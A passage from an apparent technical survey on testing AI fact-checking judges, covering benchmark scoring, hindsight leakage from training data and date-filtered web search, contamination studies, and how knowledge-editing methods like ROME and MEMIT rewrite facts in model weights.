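A judge also answers with a number between −1 and +1, and its error on a claim is the squared difference between its answer and the reference score. If the reference score is −1, a judge that answers −1 has an error of 0, one that answers 0 has an error of 1, and one that answers +1 has an error of 4. On claims with a reference score of −1 or +1, a judge that always answers −1 or +1 and is right with probability $p$ has an average error of $4(1-p)$, so it has to be right more than 75% of the time to beat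 a judge that always answers 0.

Without web search, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error, 0.45, on claims from the first quarter of 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro put more of the claims in the right one of the three categories (81%, compared with Claude's 62%), but its error was higher, 0.64, because its mistakes were more extreme. With search, Claude's error fell to 0.18 and Gemini's to 0.39. The search tool returned only pages published before the claim's date.

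Rothermel and colleagues also ran the models without search on 100 claims from each quarter since 2020. Every model's error rose after its knowledge cutoff, on average from about 0.6 to above 0.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7. Videos, which are harder to check, became more common over the period, but the error also rose on text-only claims.

The team attributes the rise to leakage, meaning that the older claims and their verdicts were in the models' training data. This probably explains part of the rise. But a model trained without any fact-checks would also do worse on later claims, because its training data would not cover the events they describe. If it answered 0 to all of them for lack of information, its error would be about 1, so even a good judge's error should rise somewhat. Either way, a score on old claims overstates how well a model will judge new ones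 from memory.

Using only claims from after the cutoff doesn't fully prevent contamination. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) estimates that 17% to 29% of such claims may still be contaminated.

### True claims that began as false ones

Fact-checkers mostly write about claims they suspect are false, and only about 0.4% of the fact-checks yielded a true claim. Rothermel and colleagues found 147 original true claims, so nearly all of the 12,453 true claims in VeriTaS are corrected versions of false ones.

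Corrections may sound different from ordinary posts, and a judge could learn to spot them. To check this, the team compared two models' errors on the 147 original true claims and 300 rewritten ones. GPT-5.2's error was lower on the rewritten claims, at 0.46 against 0.58, and Gemini 3 Pro's was almost the same on both. The difference in wording gave neither model much help, though the team accepts that a model trained on such data might learn to use it.

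Dates cause a less obvious problem. Suppose a post says a video shows this week's flood, and a fact-checker finds that it shows a flood from 2021. The rewritten claim, that the video shows the 2021 flood, is true, but perhaps nobody had published that when the post appeared. A judge that may only use pages from before the post would then have to work out for itself what the fact-checker discovered later.

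The corrections also can't show how a judge would treat the ordinary true statements that fact-checkers ignore. Many of the models lean towards "false". Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of 0.05 on the false claims and 1.21 on the true ones, where answering 0 every time would have done better. That leaning would suit the claims fact-checkers select, almost all of which are false, but it could do real damage on a platform where most posts are true.

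### Labels that can change after publication

VeriTaS uses fact-checkers' verdicts as its only reference answers, and fact-checkers sometimes revise them, as PolitiFact did with the claim that the coronavirus was engineered. The program downloads each fact-check again from the publisher's site and prefers that copy because it is likely to be the most recent. This is sensible for anyone who wants the best current answer, but a claim dated 2020 may then carry a verdict from 2021 alongside evidence that stops in 2020. The program looks up when an article was last modified if that date is missing, so the team could probably flag many of these cases. None of the seven stages rechecks a claim after its release, so later revisions would not reach the published labels unless someone rebuilt the older quarters.

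Uncertain verdicts are also rare in VeriTaS, with only 94 of the 25,000 claims in the middle of the scale. Some claims must have been impossible to settle on the day they appeared, but VeriTaS scores a judge against the fact-checker's eventual conclusion. A judge that answers 0 (uncertain) for such a claim gets an error of about 1, even if that answer was correct on the claim's date. This scoring resembles LiveFact's final-status mode, but VeriTaS lacks LiveFact's second reference answer, which gives credit for waiting.

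### What the two benchmarks show about change

Of the two, only LiveFact can show a judge changing its verdict on the same claim as evidence arrives. It can't show a judge correcting a reasonable mistake, because its labels only move from "ambiguous" to the final status. Early evidence sometimes supports the wrong answer. For example, many specialists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis until AI systems refuted it in October 2026. LiveFact counts evidence for the wrong answer as insufficient, so it would mark a judge wrong for sensibly leaning towards that answer. The final status is also fixed within days of the headline. If investigators later concluded that something other than a gas leak caused the explosion at Bandar Abbas, the claim would still be labelled "real" in the February release.

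VeriTaS covers six years, but each claim has one date and one verdict. A rise in error from one quarter to the next shows that a model's knowledge is going out of date. Because each quarter has different claims, the rise doesn't show whether the facts changed or were only newly discovered. FreshQA is better for testing how a model handles changes in the world, since it repeats the same question after the answer has changed.

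Vladika and colleagues built the closest test so far for slow changes in evidence, using successive Cochrane reviews, but it measures memory because the models had no evidence to read. A test of whether models revise their judgments would combine the dated conclusions from those reviews with LiveFact's dated evidence and follow each claim for months or years. Someone would also have to decide what conclusion the evidence supported at each date without being influenced by how the story ended.

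## How much of a fact-checker's score is hindsight?

Developers usually test fact-checkers on old claims, because those have settled labels. By the time of the test, the fact-checker may have information that nobody had when the claim appeared. This hindsight leakage makes it look better than it will be on new claims.

An AI judge may have information from after a claim was made because its training data included later news reports or fact-checks, or because it retrieved a later page in a web search. The two sources need separate remedies, because restricting the search by date doesn't remove what the model learned in training, and a model with an early knowledge cutoff can still retrieve later pages.

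### Masking the names

Lu and Setiawan measured both channels on AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims with human verdicts and web evidence. For the first channel, they asked Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, whether each of 2,554 claims was true, without giving it any evidence. They then replaced the names, places and dates with placeholders, much as LiveFact uses invented names, and asked again.

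The table gives approximate counts, calculated from the published rates.

| Claims | Number | Right with names | Right with names masked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 819 | 345 (42%) | 107 (13%) | −238 |
| False | 1,735 | 1,468 (85%) | 1,626 (94%) | +158 |
| All | 2,554 | 1,813 (71%) | 1,733 (68%) | −80 |

Without names, the model's recall on true claims (the share it marked true) fell by more than two thirds, but its accuracy fell by only three points. The model answered "false" much more often, so it got many more true claims wrong but also many more false claims right. Since 68% of the claims are false, a judge that always answered "false" would score 68%, and the model did no better than that without names. Phi-4, a model from a different developer, behaved similarly, with recall on true claims falling from 28% to 4%.

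### Did masking remove memories or meaning?

One of the claims was "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19." Masking the names turned it into a claim that some place has developed a new vaccine to fight some person, because the masking program wrongly labeled COVID-19 as a person's name. Qwen3-14B's probability for "true" fell from 1.00 to 0.00. But a human fact-checker with every newspaper from 2020 couldn't have checked the masked version either, because you can't tell what the claim is about without the names.

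Lu and Setiawan tried to answer this objection with a control. GPT-2-XL was trained on text collected up to December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims, so its training text couldn't include how those claims turned out. If masking hurt simply by removing information, it should have hurt GPT-2-XL too, but the model's recall on true claims rose from 39% to 69%. However, GPT-2-XL was only 61% accurate with the names in place, worse than always answering "false". Because it made so little use of the names, the control can't show how much a capable model would lose without them.

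Masking lowered Qwen3-14B's probability for "true" by 0.28 on true claims and 0.09 on false ones. The team argues that a general drift towards "false" would have affected both equally. However, the probability had less room to fall on false claims. The model answered "true" to about 15% of them before masking and 6% after, a proportional drop of 59%, compared with 69% for true claims. The experiment shows that the model relied heavily on names, but not how much of that reliance came from memory of the outcome.

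Studies of financial text have found other side effects of masking. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that models predicted credit downgrades less well from anonymised text, and that hindsight did not explain the difference. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023), GPT-3.5 did better with company names removed, apparently because its knowledge of the companies had interfered with its reading of the headlines.

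A cleaner test keeps the claims intact and compares two models with different training cutoffs. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with forecasting questions settled in the last quarter of 2024. It used the Brier score, the squared error of a probability between 0 and 1, so lower is better and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2, with a cutoff around the end of that quarter, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September, scored 0.204. On questions settled after both cutoffs, DeepSeek-V3.2 was slightly worse (0.23 against 0.21), so its lead on the earlier questions probably came from training data about them. Nobody has yet published this comparison for AVeriTeC.

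Memory-free models are also a better baseline than random guessing. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above 2%. A model trained on text up to 2011 had an AUC of 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random strong quarter above a random weak one, and guessing gives 0.5.) Its training data could not have contained the answers, but its general associations with dates happened to help. A study that counted everything above 0.5 as memory would have wrongly attributed this result to hindsight.

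### Evidence from after the claim

For the second channel, Lu and Setiawan had to work out when each page of evidence appeared, because AVeriTeC records only when an archive saved it. They found a reliable publication date for 40% of the 5,565 pieces of evidence, and 19% of those dates were later than the claim. For another 40% they had only the archive's date, and for the rest they had no date.

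They then gave Qwen3-14B up to five pieces of evidence per claim, in two versions. The point-in-time version included only evidence that they could date to the day of the claim or earlier, and the other version included all the evidence. Accuracy was 75.3% with no evidence, 78.2% with point-in-time evidence and 84.4% with all the evidence.

| Claims | Number | Point-in-time evidence | All evidence | Gain | Share of the total gain |
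|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence dated before the claim | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Some evidence dated before the claim | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |

For 54% of the claims, the point-in-time version contained no evidence, so the comparison was between having some evidence and having none. Lu and Setiawan therefore count only 3.1 of the 6.3 points as strict hindsight. But 3.1 points is the gain on the other 46% of claims, so it adds only 1.4 points to the total.

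Even the 3.1 points are an upper limit for that group, because the point-in-time version also leaves out old pages that are undated. Among the five pieces of evidence that the model would otherwise see on AVeriTeC, 8% were known to be later than the claim and 60% had no usable date. On QuanTemp++, a benchmark of claims about numbers, 6% were known to be later and 3% had no date, and the extra evidence made no clear difference to accuracy (0.05 points). The two benchmarks had similar shares of known late evidence, so AVeriTeC's gain probably came mostly from the undated pages. Some of those must be hindsight and others ordinary old pages, but the data don't show which are which. Late evidence could therefore account for anything from almost none of the 6.3 points to nearly all of them.

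For some of the 1,361 claims, there may have been nothing to find on the day. If false claims usually spread before anyone publishes good evidence against them, even a perfect search would leave a fact-checker without support, and a better model could not fix that. Lu and Setiawan suggest measuring how often this happens as the next step.

### New claims that models can already answer

*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* estimates that 17% to 29% of claims from after a model's cutoff may still be contaminated. The study used 901 English-language claims that fact-checkers had covered between October and December 2025. Six models each wrote a fact-check of every claim from memory. GPT-4o mini then extracted the evidence from each model's fact-check and from the human fact-checker's article, and a program scored how similar the two sets of evidence were. The study flagged a claim as potentially contaminated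 for a model if their similarity passed a threshold on all three measures.

GPT-5.2 had the lowest share of flagged claims and Qwen3.5-122B the highest. The Qwen figure is doubtful because the model's developer has not published its cutoff, so it may have seen some of these claims in training. Among the four models with known cutoffs, GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, at 23%. That is odd, because it is a weaker model than GPT-5.2 and its cutoff is almost two years earlier. The measure may partly reflect how much a model writes like a fact-checker.

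The models then checked the claims again with web search, using the DEFAME system. Macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the labels, was 2.2 to 11.3 points higher on the flagged claims than on the others. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest gap, scoring 61.2% on flagged claims and 49.9% on the others. These gaps overstate the effect on a benchmark's total score, because only some of the claims were flagged. Qwen3.5's accuracy was 10.9 points higher on flagged claims, but these made up 29% of the set and raised its total accuracy by about 3.2 points. For the other five models, the increase was between 1.0 and 2.4 points. Some of the increase may not come from memory, since well-documented topics are also easier to search for.

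Finally, the study kept only the 154 claims that none of the three measures had flagged for any model. Every model's macro-F1 was below 56% on this set. The best accuracy was 64%, lower than the 68% that answering "refuted" every time would have scored. Removing contamination explains little of this poor result, because the models scored only 55% to 61% macro-F1 on the flagged claims. The set is small, with 19 true claims, so a few lucky answers could change the ranking.

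### Does background knowledge count as contamination?

One of the flagged claims was that Ronald Reagan signed a law in 1986 requiring emergency rooms to treat anyone, regardless of immigration status. Somebody posted this in November 2025, but the facts had been public for almost 40 years, so they belong to $E(t)$, the evidence at the date of the claim. We would credit a human fact-checker for knowing them, and it makes little sense to penalise a model for the same knowledge.

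*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* calls this contamination because it aims to test whether systems can find evidence, and a model that can answer without searching isn't being tested on that. The definition is reasonable for a search benchmark, but hindsight is different because it gives a judge information that nobody could have had at the time. Removing every claim a model can answer from background knowledge would also make the benchmark less like real fact-checking, where many new claims are about old facts.

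Relying on background knowledge carries risks. Another flagged claim was that British residents over 60 can get a free television licence for life. A model may remember that the age is 75 and that further conditions apply, but it should check that these rules still hold, because governments change them. A third claim was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. Models could work out that he would be 22 that year, below the minimum age of 30 for senators. This makes the announcement unlikely, but people can announce campaigns for offices they can't hold, so a careful judge would still search for an announcement.

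A benchmark could serve both purposes by reporting results with and without search and recording whether the facts that settle each claim were public before the claim appeared.

### Why date filters let later pages through

The obvious way to exclude late evidence is to limit search results to pages from before a certain date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using about 390 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. They set the filter to the day each question opened and collected about 100 pages per question.

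| Measure | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41% | 55% |

A language model did the grading and matched human graders exactly on 76% of a sample. These question-level figures count a question even if only one page in a hundred contains a leak, so a fact-checker that reads only five pages would see fewer leaks than they suggest.

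El Lahib and colleagues found four ways that later information gets in:

- **Updated pages.** A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- **Links to other articles.** A 2016 article was clean, but a box beside it mentioned a missile launch from December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page supposedly last updated in 2020 said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Telling omissions.** A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a reader could infer that none had happened by 2024.

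Pages have more time to change when the cutoff is older. For questions from 2021, about 46% of pages contained information from after the cutoff, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

To measure the effect of these leaks, the team had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions for which the search had revealed the answer. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.24 with leak-free pages, no better than without search, and 0.11 with pages containing major leaks. These were the worst-affected questions, so the average effect would be smaller. VeriTaS also restricts its search by date, so part of the improvement it reports from search could be due to leakage.

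### Telling a model to forget

Developers also try to deal with the first channel by instructing the model, for example, to use only what was known before 2023. Li and colleagues tested such an instruction on nine models and 477 forecasting questions. Without it, the models did much better on questions settled before their cutoffs than on those settled after. The instruction closed 48% of that gap. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics, where it closed 33%, perhaps because elections get so much coverage.

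Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reliably expose the problem. When models reasoned step by step under the instruction, over 98% of their reasoning didn't refer to later events, yet the gap remained. It was larger for models trained to reason at length (0.097) than for the others (0.067).

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, found an even larger gap between the knowledge models report and the knowledge they use. They asked multiple-choice questions about 2,226 dated US economic facts, and each option included a statement about whether the model already knew the answer. When they told GPT-5 to assume it was the month before each fact's date, the share of answers claiming prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%. Its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%, compared with about 27% for guessing. In one case GPT-5 answered that it did not know Intel's share price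 at the end of January 2021, then "predicted" the correct $55.51.

Published cutoffs are a safer but imprecise guide. Llama 3.3 70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, yet Qian and colleagues found that its accuracy on these facts dropped to chance after mid-2021. Testing only after the stated date would have been safe for this model, but it would have discarded ten usable quarters.

Better instructions help. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* by Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tests a prompt that tells the model to restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their years. On questions where later events affected the answer only indirectly, this prompt raised GPT-4o's success rate from 51% to 66%. Asking it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25%, possibly because the extra reasoning led it to recall later facts.

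### Training and filtering

In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often newer models give away a future outcome when told to answer from an earlier date. With the date set one day before the event, GPT-5.4 did so 50% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 44%. With the date set 30 days before, the rates were 7%, 5% and 41%.

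The team then trained small models to criticise answers, using examples that each contained a question, a cutoff date, a possible answer and GPT-5.4's explanation of which facts came after the cutoff. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B's leak rate fell from 77% to 0.75% on the questions, but only from 22% to 14% when it wrote encyclopedia-style articles. Both tests check whether a model states later facts, and GPT-5's behaviour in the Qian study suggests that a model may still use those facts after it stops stating them. *TEMPO* (2026), another training method, makes the model date each piece of evidence and has a second model check the date. It can miss leaks because it counts undated evidence as clean.

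Other researchers try to weaken the model's memory. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes training a model from the start on text with names removed, so that it learns language but few facts about particular people or places. The program that removed the names missed 10% to 13% of them. Lu and Setiawan left Qwen3-14B unchanged and trained a small classifier on the numbers the model computes for each claim. They measured how much these numbers revealed about the eventual outcome beyond what the evidence revealed. Reducing their count from eight to two lowered this measure from 0.168 to 0.046 and the classifier's F1 score from 0.607 to 0.577. Some of the lost information was probably about the verdict, because 41% of the outcome summaries used for the measurement hinted at it.

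Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, check the model's explanation instead. They split it into separate claims and estimate how much each one moved the prediction. If claim $i$ has influence $\phi_i$, and $\ell_i$ is 1 when the claim became public only after the cutoff and 0 otherwise, the leak rate is

$$\frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|\,\ell_i}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

On questions settled after every model's cutoff, date-filtered search produced leak rates of 17% to 19%, and almost all of the leaks must have come from the retrieved pages. The team's system, TimeSPEC, cut the rates to between 3% and 4% by rejecting late claims, searching again and basing its final answer only on claims that pass. On older questions, it reduced leakage by 83% to 89% compared with date-filtered search alone and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Its final answer still comes from a model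 with the same training knowledge, though, and the leak rate doesn't measure knowledge that never appears in the explanation.

*OracleProto* by Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) is the most complete of these protocols and covers both channels. It tests a model only on questions settled after the model's cutoff, restricts the search by date, and has a second model remove any result that contains later facts. The second model never sees the question, so it can't select results that favour the right answer. In an audit of 10,000 results that passed the filter, 137 (1.37%) still contained later facts. A forecast can involve up to 20 search results, of which about eight would pass the filter. If the leaks were spread evenly, roughly one in ten forecasts with the full 20 results would still include a leak.

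Four models scored 13 to 16 points higher, out of 100, when search results were restricted only by date than when they were also filtered. Part of that difference comes from lost evidence, because the filter kept only 40% to 43% of the results and removed some legitimate ones, such as schedules published in advance. But even with the filter, search raised scores by 11 to 19 points compared with no search.

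## Can new facts be written into a model's weights?

A judge in daily use needs new information because people ask it about events after its knowledge cutoff, whereas a judge being tested on old claims has to be kept from seeing later information. Retraining a large model after every election or overturned finding would cost too much. In knowledge editing, a cheaper alternative, a program called an editor changes a small part of the model so that it gives a new answer about one fact.

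### How an editor changes one fact

Model-editing methods represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (United States, president, Joe Biden). An edit replaces the object. If it works, the model completes "The president of the United States is" with "Donald Trump".

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Most layers contain a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately, using two matrices (tables of weights). The first matrix turns the vector into a key $k$. The second, $W$, turns the key into a value $v = Wk$, which the layer adds to the token's vector. The network can be viewed as a lookup table, where the key for "United States" retrieves a value that makes the model more likely to output certain facts about the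 country.

The best-known editors work in three steps:

1. **Locate the fact.** Researchers look for the token and layer where a change affects the answer most. This is usually the last token of the subject ("States") in an early layer.
2. **Find a target value.** With all the weights fixed, the editor adjusts the layer's output for that token until the model gives the new object a high probability.
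3. **Change the weights.** The editor alters $W$ so that the key produces the target value, while disturbing the values for other keys as little as possible.

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 with ROME. Let the columns of $K_0$ be keys from a sample of other text, and let $r = v - Wk$ be the gap between the target value and the current one. ROME looks for the change $\Delta$ that meets the target exactly and has the smallest total squared effect on the sample's values. With $C = K_0K_0^\top$, the solution is

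$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

This is a rank-one update, meaning a column of numbers multiplied by a row. It changes each key's value only along the direction of $r$, by an amount that depends on the row and the key. The edited key's value changes by exactly $r$. The matrix $C^{-1}$ reduces the update in directions that the sample keys use heavily.

Here is a small invented example in which the two numbers in a value measure support for "Biden" and "Trump". Let

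$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad k=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad v=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad K_0=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The current value is $Wk = (1, 0)$, so the model answers "Biden" and the gap is $r = (-1, 1)$. The sample gives $C = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, so $C^{-1}k = (0.25, 1)$ and $k^\top C^{-1}k = 1.25$. Dividing one by the other gives the row $(0.2, 0.8)$, and

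$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}-0.2&-0.8\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad W+\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.8\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix turns $k$ into $(0, 1)$, as intended, but it also changes the outputs for both sample keys. The output for $(2, 0)$ changes from $(2, 0)$ to $(1.6, 0.4)$, and the output for $(0, 1)$ changes from $(0, 0)$, which supports neither name, to $(-0.8, 0.8)$. The total squared change is 1.6, compared with 2.5 for an update that ignores $C$, so ROME limits the side effects but doesn't remove them.

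### Batches and protected directions

MEMIT, from 2023, edits many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. If $K_1$ holds the keys of the new facts and $R$ their gaps, the update for one layer is

$$\Delta = \lambda_1 R K_1^\top\left(\lambda_1 K_1K_1^\top + \lambda_2 K_0K_0^\top\right)^{-1}$$

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between learning the new facts and preserving the old values. MEMIT's match is approximate. In the example above, with both weights equal to 1, the value would move only 56% of the way to the target.

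AlphaEdit, from 2025, gives priority to the old values. It uses a projection, a matrix that removes any part of the update that would act on the sample keys. Suppose the sample contained only the key $(2, 0)$. The projected update would be

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

which gives $k$ its target value and leaves the value for $(2, 0)$ untouched. With both sample keys protected, no direction would remain free and the edit would be impossible. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, so there is more room, but the projection still protects only facts whose keys resemble the sample.

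*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the three methods are closely related. The formula approaches ROME's exact match as $\lambda_1$ grows without limit, and AlphaEdit's full protection as $\lambda_2$ does.

Memory-based editors leave the model's original weights unchanged. SERAC keeps its edits in a separate memory, and GRACE stores replacement values that one layer uses when a matching question arrives. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes LightEdit, which stores new facts as text, adds the relevant ones to the prompt and lowers the probability of the old answer's first token.

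### Reliability, generality and locality

Researchers usually score an edit in three ways:

- **Reliability:** the edited model gives the new object when asked the question used for the edit.
- **Generality:** it also gives the new object when the question has different wording.
- **Locality:** its answers to unrelated questions are the same as before the edit.

Averaging reliability, generality and locality can mislead. In Jung and colleagues' results on ZsRE, a set of factual questions, an unedited model averaged 52% because its locality was perfect and it already gave some of the "new" answers. AlphaEdit averaged 62%, with 91% reliability, 57% generality and 38% locality. It learned most of the new answers but also changed most of the unrelated ones. LightEdit scored at least 94% on each measure.

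None of the three measures covers related facts that should also change. If a country gets a new president, the answer to "Who is married to the president?" usually changes too, but an editing method can score perfectly without updating it.

### Success rates under realistic questioning

Papers on model editing have often reported reliability above 95%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds in ordinary question answering. They took 19,249 questions from three benchmarks and used six editors to try to correct the ones Llama 2 7B had answered wrongly, starting with a fresh copy of the model for each edit. On average, the edited models answered 38.5% of these questions correctly. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. The team did not test AlphaEdit.

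The difference came mostly from how earlier researchers had tested their editors. They used teacher forcing, which replaces each token the model produces with the correct one before the model continues. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a model that starts with the wrong name is still given "Wilhelm Conrad" before it produces the last word. The tests also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer and gave credit for partly correct answers.

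Using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 questions, the team removed these advantages one at a time. The table shows the score, in percent, after each successive removal. FT-M is a simple fine-tuning method, and WISE is memory-based.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier style of test | 100 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Add instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
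| Let the model continue from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Have a language model grade the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Let the model decide where to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

ROME's results fell most when the model decided where to stop. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. One answered that April Fools' Day ends at noon on "April 1st", as the edit required, but then added "ends at noon on April 2nd". This failure would matter less for a judge that returns only a label.

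Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another. The average success rate across editors and models fell to 9.3%, or about 3% excluding FT-M. ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or less on all three models. FT-M still averaged 40.5%, but its locality fell to between 0.4% and 20%.

### Can an edited model judge the new fact?

A judge has to recognise whether a statement is true, which is different from completing a sentence. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* with nine editors and 2,000 edits per dataset. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The team then asked the edited models to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" and to give a true-or-false verdict on the statement that her mother tongue was English.

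These are MEMIT's percentages on Qwen2.5 7B:

| Dataset | Gives the new answer | Gives it after "is not" (should be low) | Judges the new statement true (should be high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 93.4 | 72.2 | 37.3 |
| ZsRE | 96.5 | 88.5 | 48.8 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 58.0 | 14.8 | 13.6 |
| MQuAKE | 69.9 | 45.6 | 14.9 |

The editing method helps explain the effect of negation. These models process text from left to right, so the vector for "Darrieux", and therefore the key, is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The edit adds the same push towards "English" in both sentences, and only later processing can take account of the "not".

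Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine editors collapse on all four datasets. The Wiki-CounterFact results don't fit that conclusion, since the edited Llama 3 8B models gave the new answer after "is not" only 4% to 8% of the time. The rates on the other datasets also need a baseline from unedited models, which the main results don't include, because "English" is a natural continuation of "her mother language is not" whatever a model has learned about Darrieux.

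The true-or-false result is more worrying for fact-checking. After the edit, the expected verdict was always "true", so random guessing would have scored 50%. MEMIT and five of the other eight editors scored below that on every dataset, and the remaining three scored above it on one dataset each. The models often completed a sentence with the new fact but rejected the same fact when it was presented as a statement. A general tendency to answer "false" may partly explain this, because the test contained no statements that should have been judged false, but a fact-checker with that tendency would still give the wrong verdict.

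### What happens after thousands of edits

News arrives continually, so an editing method has to keep working on a model it has already changed. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* reports that on Llama 3 8B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after 2,000 successive edits, but MEMIT still worked after 10,000 edits made all at once.

The difference lies in what each update protects. In its basic sequential form, MEMIT protects the original sample but ignores earlier edits, so a new edit can damage them. The changes also accumulate, and the team proves that the overall size of the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits. If the editor also protects the keys of earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does, the upper limit on that size grows only logarithmically. Batch editing has a fixed limit because it solves for all the edits together, starting from the original weights.

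The team's own method makes edits one at a time and gets the same result as batch editing. It keeps a running total of the terms in MEMIT's formula, so it doesn't have to store every edit or start again. The match is exact only when the edited layers don't affect one another's targets.

After 10,000 edits to Qwen3 8B on the CounterFact benchmark, the method's success rate was 91.3% and its generality was 49.0%. The model kept its general abilities, scoring 70.5% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits. But locality, the share of answers that stayed the same when they should have, was only 8.8%. It had already fallen to 11.3% after the first 1,000 edits.

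Batch editing also has a problem with facts that change more than once. Suppose an office passes from Smith to Jones and then from Jones to Lee. The same question produces the same key for both edits, but the target values differ. MEMIT's formula weights the two edits equally and fits the average of their targets. To avoid this, someone would have to subtract the Jones edit from the running total before adding the Lee edit.

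### Half a million questions from Wikidata

Many editing benchmarks use invented changes, such as giving Darrieux a different mother tongue. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces WikiBigEdit, a benchmark built from real changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. It contains 506,035 question-answer pairs, divided into eight periods. These cover newly added and corrected facts as well as recent events, so the benchmark mixes changes in the world with changes in Wikidata's records.

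On Llama 2 7B, ROME and MEMIT broke down within a few hundred edits. WISE lasted longer, but by 10,000 edits its accuracy had fallen to the unedited model's level.

Two ordinary methods did better across the five models. Retrieval from a memory of the new questions and answers was nearly perfect on the original questions, which it only had to look up, and scored 79% on rephrased ones. Continual fine-tuning with small sets of additional weights worked well for about the first 100,000 updates and then deteriorated. Performance held up over the whole sequence when the team merged the weights after each period, giving the new set a coefficient of 0.25. Retrieval was more accurate but took up to twice as long to answer.

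Neither method was good at combining facts. To work out which company makes the product podcasts are named after, a model needs to connect podcasts with the iPod and the iPod with Apple. The search found both facts for only about 10% of such questions. Even when it did, the models rarely combined them.

WikiBigEdit also leaves out any question with several recorded answers. This makes scoring easier, but it removes many of the disputed claims that a fact-checker would find hardest.

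### Damage to related facts

Fine-tuning can also make a model wrong about facts it already had right. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, using a network of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia in which two facts are neighbours if they share a person, place or thing. They trained four models on false replacements, such as Lyon for the capital of France, then retested the models on facts up to five links from the replaced ones that they had answered correctly before training.

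Across about 139,000 pairs of an updated fact and a related one, an average of about 36% of these answers became wrong, even though the training data included hundreds of unrelated facts meant to prevent such damage. Similar names explain little of the damage. The rate was 64% when the names were nearly identical, but those were under 1% of pairs. When the names had almost nothing in common, the rate was still 35%.

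Popular facts, meaning those whose answers appear in many other facts, were more likely to change during an update than obscure ones. This is a problem for a judge, since people probably ask about popular facts most. Zhang and colleagues found that rehearsing a small set of popular facts during the update reduced the damage.

### Editing a phrase memory

Some newer models keep part of their knowledge in a separate memory, where the model looks up a learned vector for each short run of tokens, such as "of Alex". DeepSeek and Qwen have both used this design. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) edits only this memory.

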